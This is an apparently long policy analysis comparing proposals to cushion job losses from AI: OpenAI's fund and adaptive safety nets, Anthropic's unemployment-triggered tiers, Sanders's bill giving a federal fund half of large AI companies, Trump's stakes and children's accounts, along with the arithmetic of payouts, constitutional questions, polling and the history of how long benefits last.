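The other idea, from OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, is "adaptive safety nets". Governments would first make sure that unemployment insurance, food stamps and Social Security work at scale. They would then design extra cash, training and wage insurance that start automatically when disruption from AI passes a threshold. The paper gives no thresholds or payment amounts, so nobody can yet calculate who would get the money or what the plan would cost.

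OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". OpenAI says it had received more than 400 responses by June and has since announced grants for outside researchers to turn the ideas into concrete work.

In the summer of 2026, Altman made a more specific offer to give the US government 5% of OpenAI, and suggested that other AI companies do the same. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Altman had raised the idea with President Trump and two cabinet members and had also spoken to Senator Sanders. The talks were at an early stage, and any deal might need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join.

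### Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed three sets of policies, each for a different level of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main measures to support incomes |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for many more people, and wage insurance |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically in every state, and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job |
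| Above historical peaks | Unemployment benefits that move toward one common floor, and possibly a UBI, a public wealth fund or shares for workers |

After a period of documented job search, the 22-year-old whom unemployment insurance excludes would receive the middle tier's monthly payments. In the top tier, benefits would gradually stop depending on past pay. If Ana lived in Massachusetts, her $481 a week would shrink toward the amount everyone else received, about $231 a week for a floor of $12,000 a year. Anthropic argues that after several years without work, a former lawyer has no better claim to public money than a former cashier.

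Anthropic has not proposed an amount for the common floor or chosen a tax to pay for it. It lists a UBI only as a candidate for further research, and says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the top tier. It promises to pay its "fair share" but gives no figure. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the $350 million it has committed will pay for research trials and a fellowship program. None of it is income support for displaced workers.

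The unemployment rate is a poor trigger for the top tier. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's own research institute, unemployment reaches 11.9%, still below the April 2020 peak, so a government following the rate alone would stay in the middle tier. Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work, as it did in November 2026. Anthropic also recommends watching labor force participation, wages and the labor share, but it sets no thresholds for them. A trigger based on the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with a job would at least account for people who had stopped looking.

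### Half of every large AI company

Sanders's plan is the only one written as a full bill. Sanders released its text on 18 June (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate), would impose a one-time tax that companies pay in new shares.

An AI company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a federal fund, which would then own half the company. The company would lose no cash, but each existing share would be worth about half as much. Whenever the company later issued shares, including shares given to employees as pay, it would have to issue the same number to the fund.

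The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, the hardware that runs AI, large AI models or advanced robots, so it would reach chip makers as well as AI labs. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so that the fund received half of only the AI business. That deadline is unrealistic. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to in January 1982, and Amazon or Google would have to separate data centers that serve both AI and ordinary customers.

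A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose company directors. The president would appoint the commission's members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on direct payments, health care, education, housing and similar purposes. The bill leaves the split between these uses and the eligibility rules to later laws, and it names no agency to send the payments.

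Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2026, so the bill had little chance of passing. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's stakes and children's accounts

Trump has discussed a smaller, voluntary version, in which AI companies would give the government a stake. His administration has already taken shares in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank. The administration acquired them through laws on defense production and chip subsidies, and by converting federal loans into shares. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, called the 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel a marked shift after decades in which the government generally avoided owning private companies.

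These methods work best when a company wants a grant, a loan or approval for a merger, but the leading AI labs have raised their money from private investors. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for Trump's idea. The White House had released no details by July, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described a government AI fund as an idea under discussion.

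The administration also hasn't settled who would benefit. Vice President JD Vance has said that workers whose lives AI changes should have "a seat at the table", according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials have discussed a public wealth fund and putting AI shares into children's investment accounts.

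Those accounts already exist under the name Trump Accounts. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each baby born from 2025 through 2028 whose caregiver signs up through an IRS portal, according to Fortune (2025). Older children can have accounts too, and families can add up to $5,000 a year for each child. Charities and governments can also give to whole groups, such as every child in a state, and those gifts don't count toward the limit. Children generally can't withdraw the money before the year they turn 18.

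By law, the accounts can hold only broad US stock index funds, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). Congress would have to change this rule before the accounts could hold OpenAI shares. Under the current rule, OpenAI could give shares to a charity, which would sell them and deposit the cash in the accounts. The children already have a large indirect stake in AI. Eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the S&P 500 by value, so at least $400 of a $1,000 deposit in a fund that tracks the index is invested in those companies.

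The plans differ most in who would give something up and how soon anyone could receive money:

| Plan | Who pays, and how | Who is eligible | Who would deliver it | Earliest payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | Undecided; Altman has offered 5% of OpenAI in shares | Every citizen | No agency named | After Congress creates and funds it |
| OpenAI's safety nets | Probably taxpayers, in cash | People hit by AI disruption | Existing benefit agencies | When disruption passes a threshold that Congress has yet to set |
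| Anthropic's benefits | Taxpayers at first, perhaps AI companies through new taxes | Displaced workers and new job seekers | Mainly state unemployment offices | When unemployment nears 10% |
| Anthropic's accounts | Government, perhaps with donated AI shares | Eventually all working-age adults as well as children | Probably the Treasury, which runs the existing accounts | When the holder needs retraining or has to move |
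| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of large AI companies, through new shares | Everyone in America | A federal commission runs the fund; Congress would choose who sends payments | About a year after the law passes, without court delays |
| Trump's stakes | AI companies that agree, in shares | Undecided: the public, workers or children | Undecided | For a child's account, generally at 18 |

### What the shares would pay each person

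Sanders's summary of his bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, and his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, both value the fund at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of about 343 million Americans.

Voluntary stakes would bring in far less. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. The government could sell it and give everyone $175 once, or keep it and pay out 5% a year:

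| Public stake | Value | Each person's share if the government sold it all | Each person's yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,400 | $1,020 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $2,040 | $102 |
| 2% of one $3 trillion company | $60 billion | $175 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $124 | $6 |

Even Sanders's payment would cover only about a month of the $12,000 floor. A fund that paid the floor to all 270 million adults would need

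$12,000 × 270 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ $65 trillion

That is more than nine times Sanders's fund and not far below the value of the US stock market at the start of 2026, roughly $70 trillion. If taxes recovered the payments from people who didn't need them, the fund would have to cover only the floor's net cost of $1.67 trillion a year, but it would still need about $33 trillion.

The same money would provide much larger payments if the government paid only people without work. Sanders's $350 billion a year would give $12,000 each to 29 million people, about twice the 14 million whom AI puts out of work in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The money would not replace the tax those workers used to pay. Officials would also have to decide who qualified, so the payments would be slower and more complicated than an equal dividend. Still, a fund of this size could help finance a floor for displaced workers,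 though it would fall far short of financing one for everybody.

If the $60 billion from the Axios example went into children's accounts, each of roughly 73 million children would get about $820. At 5% a year, a newborn's share would grow to about $2,000 by age 18, in 2044, which is two months of the $12,000 floor. A 35-year-old who lost a job in 2027 would get nothing. Because such accounts grow slowly, Anthropic wants the ones it proposes to start before job losses appear. Its proposal improves on the existing accounts by including adults in exposed occupations and letting them withdraw money to retrain or move, but a new account would still hold very little in its first few years.

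### Where the cash would come from

Fortune (2026) asks how a government would earn income from AI companies that need all the cash they can get. This is a serious problem because a shareholder receives cash only when a company pays a dividend or someone buys the shares. Big technology companies generally pay annual dividends worth less than 1% of their share price, and fast-growing AI companies often pay none.

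Sanders's bill bars the fund from selling shares to make payments to the public. If the companies paid dividends of 0.5% a year, a $7 trillion fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person, a tenth of what Sanders advertises. The commission could use its votes to push for larger dividends, but that would leave the companies less to spend on research and data centers.

The commission could instead sell some shares each year. Selling 5% annually would produce the $1,020, but the fund's half of each company would shrink to about 30% after ten years. If share prices rose by 5% a year or more, the payments would not fall, because the smaller stake would be worth at least as much. Shares in private companies would be harder to sell because they have no ready market. Cameron reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, which would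 make their shares easier to value and sell.

Selling shares exposes the payments to market swings. The Congressional Research Service warns that US share prices were historically high in August 2026 and that earlier investment booms in railways and the internet ended in crashes. The Nasdaq, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. A fall of that size would cut the $1,020 to about $225. A crash would reach households quickly because Sanders's bill would average the fund's value over only 12 months, whereas Alaska's dividend formula uses five years of earnings.

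According to Sanders's summary, the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. This is true only in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. Families who had come to rely on the payment would still lose most of it.

A good reason to hold AI shares despite the risk is that AI companies would probably be worth much more if AI replaced workers on a large scale, so the fund would grow just when more people needed help. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital income is 81% higher than without AI. If the fund's value rose in proportion, Sanders's payment would be about $1,850. But competition could make AI cheap, in which case the profits would go to the insurers, retailers and law firms that use it to cut their wage bills. OpenAI's fund would own some of those businesses too, so it would be a better hedge than one that held only AI companies.

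The Fulcrum objects that Altman's 5% stake would run out after ten years. It proposes making the fund permanent by having the Treasury borrow money every month and invest it. The government would keep only the investment returns left after paying interest on the debt. With a 7% return and 4% interest, covering the floor's net cost would take about $56 trillion of borrowing, well over the size of the whole economy. Borrowing could finance a modest dividend, but a crash could leave taxpayers with the debt.

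### Could Congress take half a company?

The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge Sanders's tax as unconstitutional. They could argue that it violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without fair compensation, because the bill offers none. They could also argue that it is a "direct" tax, like a tax on land, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. If judges agreed that it was a direct tax, Congress would have to raise the same amount per resident in a state with few AI shareholders as in California, which would be unworkable.

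Sanders's drafters seem to have anticipated the second argument, since they call the levy an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity". An excise taxes an activity and only has to be uniform across the country. Courts have also seldom treated a federal tax as a taking, however high the rate. But an ordinary tax doesn't give the government votes, board seats or the right to override the company's charter. Those powers make the transfer look more like a seizure of control, and they are probably its weakest point in court.

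Congress could lower the legal risk by charging a tax in money and letting companies pay in shares if they preferred. That would be close to Altman's 2.5% levy, but it would give up much of the control over AI that Sanders wants. A voluntary stake avoids the constitutional problem, but a company may not be acting very freely if it gives up shares while it needs the government's permission for something else.

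Lawsuits could delay payments even if Sanders's plan survived them. The Supreme Court upheld the main parts of the 2010 health care law more than two years after President Obama signed it. If a court froze the share transfer for that long, the fund would have nothing to pay out in the meantime.

Other critics worry about investment. Analysts told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill partly addresses this by treating a company that moves its headquarters overseas as American if its old shareholders still own most of it or its managers stay in the United States. But founders could still start new companies in London or Singapore. The full obligation also begins at the sales threshold, so a start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its equity.

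Existing shareholders include ordinary savers. Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has more than $40,000 in the eight large technology companies. If about half of those companies' value came from AI businesses that the bill covered, the tax would cost that saver around $10,000. A couple receiving $2,040 a year would recover that in about five years. Most families would gain from the start, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares, a figure Gardels cites.

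### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

Axios points out that a public stake would give the government a financial reason to help AI companies grow. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects from the right that Washington would have an incentive to make sure these companies never failed. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a government shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

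The timing of Altman's offer explains why people are suspicious. According to Tom's Hardware, he floated it days after Washington had delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. That doesn't prove he was offering shares in return for better treatment. But if the government owned part of OpenAI, a president deciding whether to delay the next model would know that a delay could make the government's shares fall.

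A larger stake would make that temptation stronger. Suppose a safety rule lowered the value of a $3 trillion company by 10%. A government with a 2% stake would lose $6 billion, a small sum in the federal budget. A government with a 50% stake would lose $150 billion, and the yearly payment to each American would fall by about $22. That is a small loss for one family, but it would give the company's lobbyists a simple argument against the rule.

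Supporters can fairly reply that the government already has a stake in every profitable company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%, and nobody thinks this stops it from regulating banks. But a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favor it over other labs, which the tax doesn't do because it applies to them all. Sanders's bill avoids such favoritism among large companies by taking half of each, while Altman's proposal would reduce it only if the other labs joined.

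Sanders tries to deal with the conflict by requiring the commission's members to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this hurts the companies' profits. They could not own AI shares or use the fund to rescue a failing company. But a later Congress could pay for a rescue with other money. A president might also be able to replace uncooperative commissioners. The bill allows removal only for misconduct or neglect, but the Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies in 2020 and 2021.

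Robodebt is another reason for caution. Australia's government was counting on the money from it and kept using an unlawful method after tribunals had rejected it. Officials who relied on AI dividends to fund the budget might be just as reluctant to accept that a profitable model was unsafe. A fund that owned thousands of companies, as OpenAI suggests, would weaken that reluctance because it would depend little on any single company.

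### Which parts could work within a year

A dividend to everyone could in principle reach people easily, because officials would not have to check their income or why they were laid off. But the United States still has no full list of people to pay. Trump Accounts could also miss people, since children get the $1,000 only if someone signs them up. Anthropic's proposed benefits would reach the people with the greatest need, but they would depend on state offices that fell behind in 2020.

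The dividends would also be least dependable if politicians controlled the amount. Sanders's bill would let Congress set the payments each year. Alaska's dividend has shrunk and jumped under the same arrangement since 2016. Shares held in an account in a child's name are harder to take back, because each family can see what it would lose. The accounts are therefore the most durable of these plans, but also the least useful to anyone who loses a job soon.

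Some pieces could be running within a year of a decision. An AI company could donate without waiting for Congress, because a charity can already put money into the accounts of every child in the country. The IRS could send a $175 or $1,000 payment to most households within weeks, as it did in 2020, if Congress provided the cash and let it be repaid later from the public shares. Congress could also quickly lengthen unemployment insurance or add a flat amount to it, since states did both during the pandemic. Wage insurance would take somewhat longer. Congress could base its rules on those of the old trade program, but the Labor Department would need staff and states would need to tell claimants about it.

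Other parts would take years. No court is likely to settle the ownership of half the AI industry within 12 months, and companies couldn't separate their AI businesses in 90 days. New accounts would take decades to hold enough to replace a wage, if they ever did. Anthropic's proposed monthly payments to people with no recent employer would need better checks on claimants than the 2020 program for the self-employed had. A $12,000 floor paid out of AI shares is not possible at anything like today's valuations.

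Repairing the payment systems requires no AI shares or Supreme Court ruling, and both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for it. The 5% of OpenAI that Altman offered would be worth about 21 times the $2 billion that Congress set aside in 2021 to repair unemployment insurance. It would give each American a single payment of $124 if split equally. Spending part of it on state computers, identity checks and a list of where to send money could get help to displaced workers weeks or months sooner, whichever tax or fund paid for that help.

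## Public opinion, votes and whether payments last

A legislature would have to approve almost every plan to share AI wealth, and later ones would have to keep it. Most Americans tell pollsters they like the idea, but voters have rejected every basic income proposal described below that reached a ballot, including one that was only for a trial.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,064 adults. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. That figure is a poor measure of how many jobs AI has taken, because if each respondent knew 100 people, about one job loss for every 300 people could produce it.

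The idea of public ownership is popular. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in late June about making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Some randomly chosen respondents saw a version that named Senator Sanders as the sponsor.

| Group | Support, Sanders not named | Support, Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
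| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

The five-point drop among all adults could be due to chance, because only about 845 people saw each version of the question. The drop among Republicans is more likely to be real. Gizmodo reported that the share who "strongly" supported the plan was three points higher when the question named Sanders.

Neither version of the poll question mentioned who would lose. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* sets out the objections, including property rights and lower investment. Respondents might answer differently if they learned that the tax could take around $10,000 from a $100,000 index fund.

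Another survey from the same month suggests that a dividend is not most people's priority. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 adults choose any of seven policies they wanted. The three most popular were taxing AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend (39.9%), free retraining (37.3%), and easier access to unemployment benefits, including for young people who can't find a first job (36.3%). The differences are too small to rank these three. Only 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing.

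### What happens when a question mentions taxes or work

Pollsters have described basic income in different ways. Gallup asked about it in 2018 and 2019 as help for workers displaced by AI. Pew Research Center asked in 2020 about a payment to every adult (*More Americans oppose than favor the government providing a universal basic income*). More recent polls by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, and by Rasmussen for the Heartland Institute, a free-market group, described payments funded by technology companies. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, reported the Heartland result.

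| Poll of Americans | What it described | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2018 | Basic income for workers displaced by AI | 48% |
| Gallup, 2019 | The same idea | 43% |
| Pew Research Center, 2020 | $1,000 a month for every adult, working or not | 45% |
| Heartland and Rasmussen | Basic income for everyone, paid for by taxing technology companies | 62% |
| Data for Progress, July 2026 | Basic income paid for by a tax on AI companies | 59% |

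Support is higher in the polls that name someone else as the payer. No poll here changed only the wording, so part of the rise may reflect growing worry about AI since 2020. But Gallup's 2018 survey also suggests that support depends on who pays. Among people who supported the program, 80% wanted companies to pay higher taxes for it, and only 46% would pay more themselves. That means about 22% of all adults supported the program and were willing to help fund it. An income floor of $12,000 for every adult would need a new tax of about 24% on everyone's earnings, or very heavy taxes on capital, and the question that most people answer yes to doesn't mention taxes that large.

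Two surveys found more support for job and training programs than for income support. Data for Progress asked about several uses for the same tax on AI companies. Job training and job creation each had 74% support and expanded unemployment insurance had 70%, compared with 59% for basic income. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), from a group that campaigns to share the gains from AI, tested 79 policies and showed respondents short arguments for and against each. After reading them, more people supported than opposed 61 of the policies. Job and training programs did clearly better than income support, taxes or public ownership.

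When pollsters ask people to choose between guaranteed jobs and a basic income, people usually prefer jobs. *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, by Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where machines do almost all paid work. Respondents preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, though consistent Democratic voters leaned more toward basic income. Respondents also wanted the profits of AI shared widely.

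The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* put a similar choice to 1,041 people in 64 countries. Respondents preferred guaranteed jobs by 52% to 39%, and by 47% to 41% in North America. Those who chose jobs talked about purpose and the company of others more than money. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, told TIME (2026) that people trust work more than they trust the AI economy to give them a stable income. The sample was young and online, so it does not represent any country's voters.

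In the same survey, 57% of respondents said they would want free public services for their community if AI automated many jobs, and only 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver help, 67% chose direct cash payments to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but doubt that their governments would deliver them, since 56% of respondents distrusted their own government.

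### What voters decided

In June 2016 Switzerland voted on whether to add a basic income to its constitution. The proposed text set no amount, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. Supporters said that automation would take jobs and that unpaid work such as caring for relatives deserved support.

The government put the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year. Under the proposed funding plan, the state would keep the first 2,500 francs of each worker's monthly pay, which would bring in 128 billion. Replacing existing benefits would save another 55 billion, leaving 25 billion to come from new taxes or spending cuts. Someone earning 2,000 francs a month would have ended up with 2,500 francs whether they worked or not. Opponents argued that many low-paid workers would quit, and 76.9% of voters rejected the proposal.

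In October 2025, Hamburg voted on a much smaller proposal to test several versions of basic income on 2,000 residents for three years, at a cost of up to €50 million. Supporters said a city should gather evidence before anyone decided on a national policy. The city government said the trial was too expensive and would add little to the earlier German trial's findings. About 63% voted against it. On the same day, a majority approved a stricter climate target for the city, so voters were not rejecting every ambitious proposal.

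Oregon's Measure 118, which more than three quarters of voters rejected in November 2024, was the closest proposal to a modern AI dividend. It would have taxed large companies 3% on their sales in the state above $25 million and shared the money equally among residents, about $1,600 a year each. Opponents, including the Democratic governor and many businesses, said that companies would raise prices and that the state budget would suffer. A tax limited to AI companies might do better, because it would be harder to present as a tax on groceries. Still, as in Oregon, a proposal to make companies pay can lose badly once a well-funded campaign explains how customers might end up paying.

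### States that have banned guaranteed income

Several Republican-led states have stopped their cities and counties from running guaranteed income programs. Arkansas passed a ban in 2023, and Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota followed in 2024. Supporters of the bans argued that the payments discourage work and misuse taxpayers' money.

Texas went to court to stop a plan by Harris County, which includes Houston, to pay about 1,900 low-income households $500 a month for 18 months out of federal pandemic money. In April 2024 the attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued, arguing that the Texas constitution forbids local governments from giving public money to individuals. The Texas Supreme Court blocked the payments while the case continued. The county then limited what recipients could buy, but the state challenged the revised plan too.

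These laws would not stop Congress from paying people directly, as it did with the relief checks. They would matter more for a federal program that states had to run or could refuse. Anthropic's proposed benefits would go mainly through state unemployment offices, and in 2021 about half of the states ended some or all federal unemployment benefits before they were due to expire.

### Politicians who shifted in 2026

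In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a conservative who had been wary of basic income, said that AI had made it worth serious consideration. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, published by a network that promotes basic income, reports that Merz's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggested it could cushion the disruption. The head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number. In January, Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that some form of basic income might be needed to soften job losses, but said it was not government policy. Neither government has proposed a payment.

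American politicians have moved toward public ownership of AI companies rather than a guaranteed income. Nolan (2026) reported in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Sanders both want the government to force AI companies to hand over half of their equity. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, thinks the Trump administration and leading progressives now both believe that a few private owners should not keep all the wealth.

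That agreement is shallow. Sanders's plan would change who runs the companies, but Trump's voluntary stakes would not. Most traditional Republicans oppose government stakes, and Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, note that the left-wing economist Robert Reich has attacked Trump's deals too. Young Americans also have little loyalty to either party on living costs. In the Axios poll, 36% trusted neither party to bring those costs down, 26% trusted Democrats and 22% trusted Republicans.

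### The case against

The strongest conservative argument against an income floor is that work gives people company, status and a reason to get up, and research on unemployment suggests that cash does not replace these. A government that could satisfy displaced workers with a monthly payment would also be under less pressure to help them find work. Polls suggest that many people share this worry. But a floor does not stop anyone from working, and the alternative, guaranteed jobs, is hard to build. Each job needs a supervisor, a workplace and useful work, which is partly why the Austrian pilot cost more than it added to participants' incomes. No government has shown that it can create millions of such jobs in a year.

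The second objection is cost. The calculations support this objection more strongly for a floor that pays everybody than for one that pays only people without work.

The Western Journal's writer argues that basic income breeds dependency. A more serious version of this objection is that people who depend on the state lose power. Workers have leverage because they can strike or quit and because governments need their taxes. People who live on a state payment have neither form of leverage, and if AI did most of the work, a future government could cut the payment without hurting the economy much. Pensioners also depend on the state, but they defend their benefits very effectively by voting. The security of an income floor would likewise depend on elections.

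Some on the left share this concern but object that cash leaves ownership untouched, so the people who control AI would still decide how it changed workplaces and public debate. Wilkins and Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argue that public stakes could give citizens a say in those decisions. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports the goal but warns that owning shares would tie the public's interest to the companies' profits. Neither objection is a reason to leave displaced workers without money in the meantime, since a government could pay a floor and change ownership as well.

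### What recipients came to think

Recipients in the OpenResearch trial did not come to value work less. Their average score for agreement with statements about the importance of work was 2% higher than the control group's. They were also more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid.

OpenResearch explains this through interviews. Some recipients who had no formal job at the start had one by the end, and they credited their own effort as well as the money. One, Kenzie, had been customizing tennis shoes and painting murals while living with her parents. She used some of the money to train for an insurance license and found a job. She said the program had transformed her life, but that her former husband would have done nothing good with the same opportunity. The interviews offer a plausible explanation but don't test it, because many people in the control group also found work in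 those years.

David Broockman and colleagues, who studied the same participants, found that the payments had little or no effect on whether they voted or on most of their political views. The German recipients did not become more supportive of basic income either. People who think that others would waste the money are unlikely to campaign for everyone to have it.

The trials may understate how politically active recipients of a public program would become. The trial money came from private donors and had a known end date, so nobody could save it by voting. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that as Social Security grew, older Americans became much more politically active, and that those on low incomes were especially likely to act to defend it.

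### Why some payments last

Advocates of universal payments often say that programs for the poor become poor programs, because better-off voters have no reason to protect them. The best-known evidence for this is a 1998 study by the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme. It compared rich countries in the 1980s and found that those which targeted benefits most tightly at the poor reduced inequality least, because their total budgets were smaller. But in 2013 Ive Marx and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer data and found that the pattern had largely disappeared. Paul Pierson's 1994 study of the Thatcher and Reagan governments found that means-tested programs had not fared consistently worse than universal ones.

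The history of individual programs is also mixed:

| Program | Who gets it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | Retired workers who paid in | Payments have risen automatically with prices since 1975. A 1983 law cut them by raising the pension age over several decades |
| Earned Income Tax Credit | Mostly low-paid working parents | Congress has expanded it several times since 1975 |
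| Cash welfare for poor American families | Very poor parents, many without jobs | Congress ended the guarantee in 1996 and fixed the funding, which has since lost about half its value |
| Alaska's dividend | Nearly all residents | Politicians have set it below the formula since 2016 |
| Monthly child tax credit | Most American families with children | It expired after six months |
| British winter fuel payment | All pensioners, until 2024 | Ministers took it from about 10 million people, then restored it to most of them within a year |

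Some benefits for the poor are easily cut, but not all. Congress cut cash welfare, which went mainly to parents without jobs, but expanded the tax credit for people with low pay. This fits polls in which people are more willing to help those who work or are trying to. Britain repeatedly cut Universal Credit, including for people in work, so linking a benefit to work does not fully protect it.

Paying everyone is not enough to make a payment last. Alaska's dividend goes to nearly all residents, but they pay no tax that would make them feel they had funded it, and it competes with schools for money each year. Social Security has its own payroll tax, which Franklin Roosevelt wanted so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the program. Its benefits also rise without a vote, so opponents have to pass a law to cut them. The child tax credit lacked this advantage, and its supporters needed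 a new law to keep it. The winter fuel payment had no such protection either, but millions of older voters noticed its loss at the same time.

An income floor with the best chance of lasting would have no end date, rise automatically with prices and have its own source of revenue. It could still be targeted. Linking it to past or future work would help politically, but a strict link would exclude a 22-year-old who has never been hired. Counting study, caring and job search would exclude fewer people but require more checks and lead to more mistakes.

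### Would displaced professionals change the coalition?

Lawyers and programmers vote, donate and know how to lobby, and they would need public help if AI put them out of work. Yotam Margalit's 2013 study gives some reason to think their views would change. He surveyed the same Americans several times around the 2008 financial crisis and found that losing a job sharply increased support for welfare spending, especially among Republicans. The effect faded as people found new jobs, but it might last if AI kept people out of work for years.

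Similarly, in March 2020, as millions of people were losing work through no fault of their own, the Senate passed the largest pandemic relief law 96 to 0. Most of the aid ended within 18 months, as employers began hiring again.

Displaced professionals might not campaign for the same program as poorer people. A $12,000 floor would replace 8% of a $150,000 salary. Someone losing that salary has more to gain from wage insurance or from unemployment benefits without today's low caps, and might campaign for those instead. Under Anthropic's proposal to move everyone toward one common benefit, former high earners would face the largest drop.

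The people paying for the floor would also change. In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's research institute, many office workers lose their jobs while wages in other occupations rise, so electricians and nurses would pay tax to support former lawyers, many of whom would still own houses and shares. The taxpayers might resent that, particularly if AI's owners paid little tax. The 14 million extra unemployed people would be less than a tenth of the adult population, so they could not win a national vote alone. They would need support from workers who feared losing their own jobs, and that fear might do more than the layoffs to keep a payment in place.
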